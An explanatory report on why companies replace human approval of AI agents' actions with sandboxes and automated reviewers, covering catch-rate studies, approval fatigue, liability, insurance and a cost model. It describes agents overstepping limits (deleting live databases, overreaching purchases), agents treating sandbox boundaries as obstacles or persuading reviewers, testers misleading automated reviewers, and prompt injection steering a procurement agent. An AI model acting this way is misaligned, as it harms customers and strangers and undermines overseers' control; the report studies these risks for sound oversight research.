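# Removing human approval from AI agents: commercial pressure, liability and insurance

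## AI agents, human approval and the ways a loss can be allocated

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money, as well as producing text. The most cautious way for a company to oversee an agent is human approval, in which a person signs off on a particular action before the agent carries it out. Approval is slow because the agent has to wait while someone reads the request. It also leads to approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention after approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Many companies have therefore stopped approving each action and rely on substitutes such as sandboxes and automated review. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. In automated review, a second AI system replaces the person who allows or blocks the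 agent's proposed actions.

A company that stops requiring human approval for its AI agents' actions gains speed, but if an agent does something destructive, the harm may fall on someone else, such as a customer or a stranger. A firm's retained share is the fraction of the expected loss caused by its choice that the firm itself bears. This share depends on tort law, contracts and insurance. A firm with a small retained share has less financial reason to keep requiring human approval.

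### What an agent does, and who stands around it

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from chatbots by the loop they work in. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In the company's example, a chatbot could transcribe the receipts from a business trip, while an agent reads each photo, picks a category and files the claim in the expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

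Anthropic breaks an agent into four components. The model does the reasoning. A harness holds the instructions and guardrails the model works under, tools connect it to services such as email or a database, and the environment determines which files and systems it can reach. Training shapes only the model, and the business that uses the agent often chooses much of the rest. This matters when assigning blame, because a well-trained model can still do a lot of damage if its permissions are set carelessly.

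The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates an agent's action-space, meaning what it can reach and change, from its autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. An agent that can write to a payments database but must follow a rigid procedure has a wide action-space and little autonomy. A company that replaces human approval with a sandbox is therefore replacing a limit on the agent's autonomy with a limit on its action-space.

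Several companies are usually involved when an AI agent harms someone. The developer builds the AI model or the agent product. A vendor or integrator may resell that product or connect it to a customer's systems. The deployer uses the agent in its own business or offers it to its customers, and the user, often the deployer's employee, gives it instructions. The injured third party may never have dealt with any of them. IMDA lists more roles, separately identifying platform providers and the makers of the tools that agents connect to, and one company can have several roles at once.

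An AI agent cannot pay for a loss. The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law it means someone who acts for another party, the principal, and can bind that principal to a deal. An AI agent has no legal personality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says it can therefore owe nothing, so any duty has to rest with someone else. Drawing largely on Indian contract law, it expects a court to treat the AI agent as the deployer's instrument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is less confident that liability law fits. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice when developers, application builders, deployers and users all contributed to it.

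### Four arrangements

The choices are clearest in coding agents, which write software and run commands on real machines, because their developers publish the settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. A company can loosen either control without changing the other.

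The strictest arrangement in practice is to require approval for every action that might change something. According to Anthropic, the Manual mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, lets the agent read the project's files freely but stops it before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. The person sees the proposed command and can refuse it. This offers protection only if the person understands the command and is still reading the prompts after hours of work. Approval can also lapse gradually without anyone deciding to end it. *Permission modes*, the data company Snowflake's documentation for its coding agent, lists "always allow" among the possible answers to a prompt, and a user who picks it will normally not see another request for that tool on that machine.

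A person has less to review when an agent works in a sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. In the standard Codex preset, the agent reads, edits and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Somebody also has to set the sandbox's boundary, and nobody checks individual actions inside it. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can still delete the agent's working folder. If the folder contains the password to a live database and the network is open, the sandbox does not protect the database.

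Automated review keeps the sandbox boundary but has an agent, instead of a person, decide whether to approve requests to cross it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. When Codex asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent checks the request against the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. It gives a reason for each denial so that Codex can look for a safer route, and repeated denials stop the run. The reviewer is separate because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat the boundary as an obstacle to get around. The paper acknowledges that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox and that testers misled it into approving commands.

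Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, is now the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions and does not need a sandbox. File reads and ordinary edits within the project proceed without review, and a second model reviews most other actions. That model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent might otherwise persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. People still set the policy, and the system alerts them again if the reviewer keeps blocking the agent. Snowflake tells customers that its auto mode "isn't a security boundary".

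If nothing checks an agent's actions, they run immediately. The first time someone opens an interactive session with Claude Code's bypass mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks, and the program closes if they decline. A few commands, such as one that would erase the user's home directory, still bring up a prompt, but the user can switch that off too. The user's main decision is therefore where to run the agent, and Anthropic tells people to use the mode only on isolated machines where the agent cannot damage the host system.

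An agent that never asks for approval may still be restricted in what it can do. OpenAI lets users turn off Codex's approval prompts under any sandbox setting, including one that only allows it to read files. Running an agent "without approval" can therefore be fairly safe or reckless, and anyone judging a company's conduct after an accident would want to know which kind of setup the company used.

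### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

A person can also review the work after the agent has finished. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits project files freely and the programmer reads the changes later. Programmers can tolerate this because version control software keeps earlier versions of the code, so a bad edit is easy to reverse. Later review prevents harm only where someone can undo the mistake, or where the mistake stays harmless until a later step, such as releasing the code to customers.

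For that reason IMDA advises organisations to require approval before irreversible acts, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its own IT requests by how reversible the work is. The agent handles password resets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of its work every two weeks. If Dayos could only partly reverse a repair, the agent writes a diagnosis and an engineer approves the repair before it runs. Dayos does not use the agent for security changes or releases to live systems.

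Some practices fall between approval and later review. Claude Code's plan mode shows the user a whole plan before the agent starts editing, so the user judges the strategy rather than each step. That approval can't cover problems that nobody foresaw when the plan was approved. Other users watch the agent work and step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports, citing a study by Anthropic, that experienced users let Claude Code work for longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often during complex tasks.

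Human oversight includes all the ways people supervise an agent, including human approval. A company that removes approval may still monitor the agent, and it could offer that monitoring as evidence of reasonable care. However, an employee monitoring the agent may notice a deletion too late to stop it.

### Tort, contract and insurance

A loss stays with whoever suffered it unless something moves it. Tort law can make one party compensate another for harm, even if the two have never dealt with each other. A contract can move a loss between the parties who agreed to it. Insurance moves it to an insurer in return for a premium.

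A July 2026 statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology, uses the division between tort and contract throughout. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the division as one between responsibilities people take on voluntarily, mainly by contract, and those the law imposes, mainly through tort. The taskforce's view does not bind courts, as Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* pointed out about the draft, but lawyers have little other guidance because few AI cases have reached the courts.

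Negligence, the usual ground in tort, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A van driver who reads his phone and hits a cyclist is negligent. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that in the United States, someone harmed by an AI agent would have to prove that the developer or the user did not act as a reasonable person would. Strict liability applies whether or not anyone took reasonable care. If a manufacturer ships a factory robot with a faulty sensor and the robot crushes a worker's hand, American law can hold the manufacturer liable however carefully it inspected its products. It is harder to say whether faulty software can lead to the same result.

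Vicarious liability is one party's liability for the wrongs of another who acts on its behalf. For example, a van driver's employer pays for the injuries the driver wrongfully causes to a cyclist, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that, under English law, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI agent's acts because the agent is not a legal person. An employer is still vicariously liable for a human employee who does wrong while using AI. Even without vicarious liability, the taskforce considers, in a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, that a "developer and/or deployer" would very likely be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This wording does not settle how liability would be divided between the two companies, which they would be expected to dispute.

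Companies in the chain can settle that question between themselves in advance by contract. The law firm Ashurst lists the usual tools as warranties, indemnities and liability caps. A warranty is a promise about what a product is or does. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. For example, a software vendor might promise to pay if someone sues its customer over code that the vendor copied. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. A hosting company might limit a customer's claim to the fees paid over the past year, which leaves the customer to bear any loss above that amount.

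Contracts generally bind only the parties to them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an injured stranger has to rely on the common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence, and may find no remedy there. It also says the taskforce left open how dividing risk in advance by contract would interact with negligence where several AI agents are involved.

Insurance shifts a loss from the policyholder to the insurer. Liability insurance pays claims that other people bring against the policyholder. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of restoring its files. The policyholder usually pays the first part of a loss, the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy's limit. Exclusions list the kinds of loss the policy does not cover. A policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI losses may still cover them, which insurers call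 silent cover. Affirmative cover expressly states that the policy pays for specified AI losses. An insurer that has paid can often take over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused the damage, which may shift the loss to that party.

### A deleted database

Suppose a small firm runs appointment software for hair salons. It keeps their bookings and client lists on its production system, the live system that customers use. One of its engineers works with a coding agent, which the firm rents from a developer, and has given it credentials for the live database. The firm has turned off approval prompts to save time. The engineer asks the agent to delete some old test data. The agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and deletes it.

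The case is invented but plausible. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a production database. One ordinary cause of dangerous actions, according to Anthropic, is an agent's belief that a shared resource exists only for testing.

Requiring approval for every action would have shown the engineer the command, but the engineer might have approved it without checking it properly. A sandbox would have protected the data if the firm had kept the credentials out of the sandbox. Automated review might well have blocked such a destructive command, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automated reviewer had identified the danger and then wrongly treated the user as having consented. A vague instruction like "Clear out some old test data" makes that error more likely.

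The salons' contract with the software firm caps liability. If the engineer was careless, the firm is liable for that carelessness. A salon's client who turns up for an appointment that no longer exists has no contract with the firm and could sue it only in tort. The firm can try to recover what it owes from the developer, but the developer's terms include another cap, and the developer may argue that the engineer clicked to accept responsibility. The firm can also claim on its insurance, if the policy covers an AI agent's mistakes. Until a payment comes through one of these routes, the salons bear the loss of their records, though they had no say in whether the agent should ask for approval first.

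## How approval prompts gave way to sandboxes and automated review

Coding agents provide the best record of how companies gave up human approval, because their developers publish usage data. At the start of 2026, a programmer tired of the prompts in Claude Code or Codex could do little except loosen the checks or turn them off. By December, automated review was the default setting in Claude Code and was available in Codex and Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

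### A year of changing defaults

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview. Its engineers thought the mode would suit people who had been running Claude Code with no checks, but wrote that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who read every prompt carefully. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April, and Trębacz and colleagues presented it as an alternative to both frequent prompts and a full-access mode that enforced no limits.

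Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August unless the user had set a different default. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those who reach Claude through a cloud provider, still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. That exception ended within weeks, with a version of Claude Code that was out by 28 September, when Aleinikov described the new default in *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider. In late October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before switching their organisations over.

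Some sessions still start with human approval. Administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Manual mode is the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and for unattended runs. In unattended runs in Manual mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the company's own rules or software grant it.

Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default starts someone's session in auto mode. Even so, a deployer that never changed its settings could have started 2026 with human approval and ended the year without it, because the developer changed the default.

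Amazon followed in November. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a reviewer, currently an Anthropic model, that handles actions the user's own rules don't cover. It approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers doubtful ones to the user.

Sandboxes account for more of the reduction in human approvals than the attention to automated review suggests. In an illustrative snapshot OpenAI published of 10,000 actions from its internal use of Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review handled the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual approval mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops. The ratio would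 differ at a company with a tighter or looser sandbox.

Anthropic's engineers complained that a sandbox has to be configured for each new capability, and that anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A small firm with one busy engineer may never do the configuration.

### What companies gain

The largest benefit is that the agent can keep working when nobody is there. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Zhou also usually has three or four sessions running at once. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of both habits, because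 Zhou would have to stay awake for the overnight run and keep switching between the parallel sessions.

Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. This compares people who chose auto mode with people who didn't. Teams with good automated tests and plenty of work suited to agents had more reason to switch, and they would probably have shipped more anyway. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

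*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites a natural experiment by Sarkar, who found that organisations using the coding agent in Cursor, a code editor, merged 26% more changes than organisations that didn't. If Anthropic's further 25% came from removing prompts alone, that would be about as large an increase as the agent itself brought. The two numbers come from different products and measures, so this is a rough check, but it is a reason to suspect that some of Anthropic's 25% reflects who adopted auto mode rather than the effect of removing prompts.

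Anthropic chose which customers to feature in Vorwerck's article, and their accounts are useful mainly as evidence of what buyers wanted. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Nuro's engineers hated the prompts, but its security and legal staff would not let anyone skip permissions altogether. At Gusto, which sells business software to small companies, Martin Emde had watched permission fatigue slow the team down. Auto mode had denied at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and connected the tool to its sales and customer support systems, so the change there reached well beyond programmers.

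All three companies kept human approval for some actions. Zhou still checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Garner's platform engineering manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, turns auto mode off when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman told Vorwerck. Anthropic gives similar advice about high-stakes changes.

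### Approval was already a formality for many users

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. In a one-week sample of command-line sessions with Amazon's Kiro, Giri and Raina found that the agent asked permission before 15.8% of its tool calls and that users approved 97.1% of the requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking for approval of every action.

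An approval rate of 97% is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because nearly all the requests are harmless and an alert person would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's Auto-review, an automated system unaffected by fatigue, approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it in internal use.

Many users changed their settings so that agents asked for approval less often. As of June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were very broad, typically approving anything run through Python. Since a Python program can do almost anything on the machine, Anthropic treats such a rule as practically the same as approving every command. The share of users with a rule of this general kind was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started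 with permission checks bypassed altogether, and 62% of users had either bypassed the checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Kiro's users did this less often, starting 13.4% of sessions with every tool trusted. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of internal users who had approved every command beginning with "python".

*AI Coding Agent Permissions* (CodeReport Global, 2026) reports a survey of 203 coding-agent users. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Presumably they thought the code was what they needed to check. That would have been reasonable when these tools produced only code, but an agent can delete a database without leaving any trace in the code it hands over.

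Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They concluded that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Interviewees in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, the time they had and how much they trusted the agent. People save their attention for the moments that seem to deserve it, and Anthropic's own data fit this. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual permission requests. They weren't necessarily catching dangers, though, since a person can reject a plan simply because they would rather do the work differently.

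### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions it stops, whether the reviewer is a person or an AI system. Measuring it requires showing the reviewer actions already known to be dangerous and counting how many it stops. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

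The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in the comparison can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

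A tired person reading prompts alongside auto mode would have added almost no protection here. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The decline suggests approval fatigue, but there may also be another cause. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt was timed at random, and testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with. Fatigue is in any case only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

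Anthropic sells the product that performed better in this comparison, so the design deserves a close look. The testers had no database of their own to lose and were being paid to get through a task. The engineer at the salon software firm might well have paid more attention to a command that would delete the firm's own live data. On the other hand, the testers should have been helped by knowing that someone was watching, and by how blatant the command was, since real mistakes by agents often look like sensible problem-solving. It isn't clear whether, on balance, the test made people look better or worse at catching mistakes than they are. But they would have had to do more than six times better to match auto mode, and it is hard to believe that working on their own code would make that much difference to most of them.

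The 89% is also somewhat doubtful, because blatant commands are easier for an automated reviewer to catch as well. Anthropic's March results on a more realistic set were a little worse. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in the company's own sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaned towards dangers that someone had noticed, because it consisted of actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged later.

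OpenAI said real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test Auto-review on, so it used invented cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. Auto-review missed nearly 10% of these cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, built attacks to find weaknesses in auto mode. After Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the system, its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading that figure as the miss rate in ordinary work. Across these tests, automated review missed between a few per cent and a sixth of the harmful actions. That is far better than the testers managed, but a good deal could still go wrong in a company that runs agents all day.

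A reviewer could achieve a perfect catch rate by blocking everything, so its false alarm rate matters too. In March, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the tester study.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's comment on the announcement, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. Willison points to the remaining 11% and is more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to make 720 injection attempts against each of several models, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running auto mode. This was mostly due to the models themselves rather than automated review, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded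 against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed. In the same tests, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review and 19.03% against the same model with full access, though OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. Willison wants independent confirmation, and would rather rely on a sandbox than on any reviewer, running agents where they can't reach anything that would do harm in the wrong hands.

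### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions, which avoids the problem of testers with nothing at stake. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had consented. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

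The users chose their own mode. This matters because an engineer who, like Kunsman at Gusto, uses auto mode for routine jobs and manual approval for production infrastructure will have the worst accidents under manual approval, even if approval is the better safeguard. Anthropic does not indicate that it adjusted for the kind of work done in each session.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Auto mode sessions run longer, so they may contain more for the safety system to flag. If it flagged them about 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. Many of the "manual" users also had rules that approved most commands in advance. The comparison therefore shows how auto mode performs against manual approval as people practise it. It doesn't show whether auto mode would beat a person who reads every command, which Anthropic's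 own engineers doubted in March.

### Independent experiments

Researchers with no product to sell have also found that people are poor reviewers, though usually not as poor as Anthropic's testers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants had been told beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

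This experiment tested the review of finished code. Approving a command before it runs is a quicker decision with less to look at, but several of the results are still relevant. Skilled Python programmers caught more defects than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. If vigilance fades after a single success, it is unlikely to last when nearly every approval request is harmless.

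Evidence from outside coding is more limited, but in some ways more favourable to human approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel, purchases and personal data. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a pass to an airport lounge. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

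Yan's participants had much easier conditions than a working programmer. A session took about 11 minutes, the prompts explained each action in plain language, and participants should have refused more than a third of the actions. Someone who expects trouble every third time is more likely to read the prompt than a programmer on the sixtieth harmless request of the afternoon. The tasks also differed. Participants were judging whether a purchase went too far, and many may have been happy to have the assistant buy travel insurance.

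Yan's version of automated review blocked 53.9%, which looks slightly worse than people on their own, though the study wasn't set up to test such a small difference. The automated reviewer flagged all seven cases of overreach, but it passed them to the users, who approved 46% of them. When an automated reviewer leaves the decision to a person, the overall catch rate can be no higher than the person's. Claude Code and Codex largely avoid this limit by refusing the action and letting the agent look for another way. Kiro is more exposed because it sends doubtful cases to the user. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of a reviewer who gets tired, in which sending that person too many requests makes the system less safe, even when each request seems worth checking.

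A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They did worst, blocking 97 of 245 overreaching actions (about 40%), though they felt about as much in control as the other participants. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to decide at the moment of action, and they then approved two-thirds of what they were asked about.

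*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, with 48 participants on live web pages. The strategy affected how often users faced a problematic action more reliably than it affected their ability to correct one they could see. When the agent worked from a plan, it attempted fewer problematic actions, but users' ability to stop the remaining ones did not improve as much. This is some support for limiting what an agent sets out to do, whether through a plan or a sandbox, over relying on people to notice problems.

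Researchers at the Social Science Research Council concluded from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that users could step in usefully only if they understood the system, could see what it was doing and had enough control to act before a small divergence became a serious failure. None of these studies measures catch rates among bank staff or customer service agents, so the figures from coding can't simply be applied to them, especially as a mistaken payment or message may be harder to reverse than a bad edit.

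### The case for repairing human oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people oversee agents badly but draw the opposite lesson. They blame the design of the tools and of the job. They say a reliable overseer needs attention, knowledge of the field and a grasp of what the agent is currently doing. But the overseer is usually also the agent's user, who is trying to finish a task, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. So people fall back on quick judgements. They also get less practice at the underlying work, which leaves them less able to judge it later.

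The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As a machine does more, its human operator loses skill and awareness but must still take over when it fails, which happens rarely and in the difficult situations the operator is now least prepared to handle.

Automated review fits the description fairly well. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. By then the agent has repeatedly attempted things that the reviewer flagged as dangerous, and the person who must now decide may have spent the past two hours doing something else. Seeing far fewer prompts should reduce that person's fatigue, but they have also lost track of the work.

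Mitchell and colleagues also worry about training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can push agents towards confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which give the next user even less information to judge by. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

Their proposals cover both developers and deployers. A developer could require users to write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or ask them at a risky moment what assumption their approval rests on. It could also group related actions for users to review together and leave routine checks to software. A deployer could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. It could avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from a quick approval,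 and drop output targets that discourage careful review. It could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic's vendor did with the 1,053 testers. The deployer could then measure its own catch rate instead of relying on Anthropic's.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action it is about to take, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They don't expect better explanations of the agent's reasoning to solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, few people read them closely, and they can increase misplaced trust. They also reject the idea that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because that training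 relies on the approval of the same worn-out users.

Some experimental evidence supports them. Yan's participants did far better with a few plain-language prompts than Anthropic's testers did with a long stream of technical ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice may account for part of the increase. Rest alone is less promising. Even if breaks had restored every tester in Anthropic's study to the level of the first few minutes, the testers would have refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

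No experiment has yet compared a redesigned approval process with automated review, so nobody knows how much of the gap better design could close. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues want limits on what an agent may do without asking, machine checks for whatever needs no judgement, and human attention reserved for decisions that need it. A company with a well-drawn sandbox, automated review and manual approval for its production systems already has much of that. It probably lacks the slower and more expensive part, in which trained people have time to examine the few requests that reach them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and a deployer that bought auto mode to ship more pull requests would lose some of that increase.

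## When it pays a firm to drop human approval

Human approval adds a cost to every action, while the harm it prevents is rare and may fall on somebody else. Whether a firm gains by dropping approval depends on the cost of review, the size of the harm, how often the reviewer would catch the mistake, and how much of the damage the firm would have to pay for.

### The cost of one more review

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* starts with the example of a procurement agent that a manufacturer allows to reorder supplies. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival vendor's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the same page would have placed one bad order. A mistake therefore does more damage when the actions that follow it also go unreviewed.

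The book puts this into a formula for the expected cost per action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,000 gives an h of $1. The first term is the firm's spending on review. The second is the expected harm, which grows faster than a does if errors spread.

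If errors don't spread, β is zero and the best policy is all or nothing. The firm should review everything when h is larger than c, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, leaving slightly more actions unreviewed saves c per action and adds h(1 + 2βa) in expected harm. Costs are lowest where the two are equal:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

A negative answer means reviewing everything, and an answer above 1 means reviewing nothing.

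Suppose a review costs $2, which buys about two minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, and that h is $1 and β is 1.5. The firm should then leave a third of actions unreviewed. Its total cost per action would be $1.83, made up of $1.33 for reviews and $0.50 in expected harm, compared with $2.00 if it reviewed everything and $2.50 if it reviewed nothing. The share left unreviewed falls quickly as h rises relative to the review cost. In one of the book's examples, β is the same but h is 80% of the review cost, and the firm should leave only 8% of actions unreviewed.

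The book acknowledges that nobody has estimated these parameters for a real agent, so the dollar figures here only illustrate how the parts interact. The book also borrows a rule from Gordon and Loeb's work on information security, that a firm should spend at most about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. Under the best policy in the example above, the firm spends $1.33 to reduce an expected loss of $2.50, which is 53%, so the formula and the rule can disagree.

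### Weak reviewers and other people's losses

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every harmful action and that the firm pays for all the harm. The extension below relaxes both assumptions. It is only an illustration and does not come from the book. Let q be the catch rate and s the retained share. Reviewed actions now do harm when the reviewer misses the problem, and the firm pays only the fraction s of any harm, so its own cost per action is:

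c(1 − a) + sh[(1 − q)(1 − a) + a(1 + βa)]

This is lowest at

a* = (c − sqh) / (2βsh)

with the same limits of 0 and 1. The table keeps c at $2, h at $1 and β at 1.5.

| Catch rate (q) | Retained share (s) | Actions left unreviewed | Firm's cost per action | Others' cost per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 33% | $1.83 | $0 | $1.83 |
| 13.6% | 1 | 62% | $2.28 | $0 | $2.28 |
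| 100% | 0.7 | 62% | $1.60 | $0.36 | $1.96 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 100% | $1.00 | $1.50 | $2.50 |

If reviewers have the same 13.6% catch rate as Anthropic's testers, a firm that pays for all the harm leaves 62% of actions unreviewed. Its total cost is only 22 cents lower than with no review.

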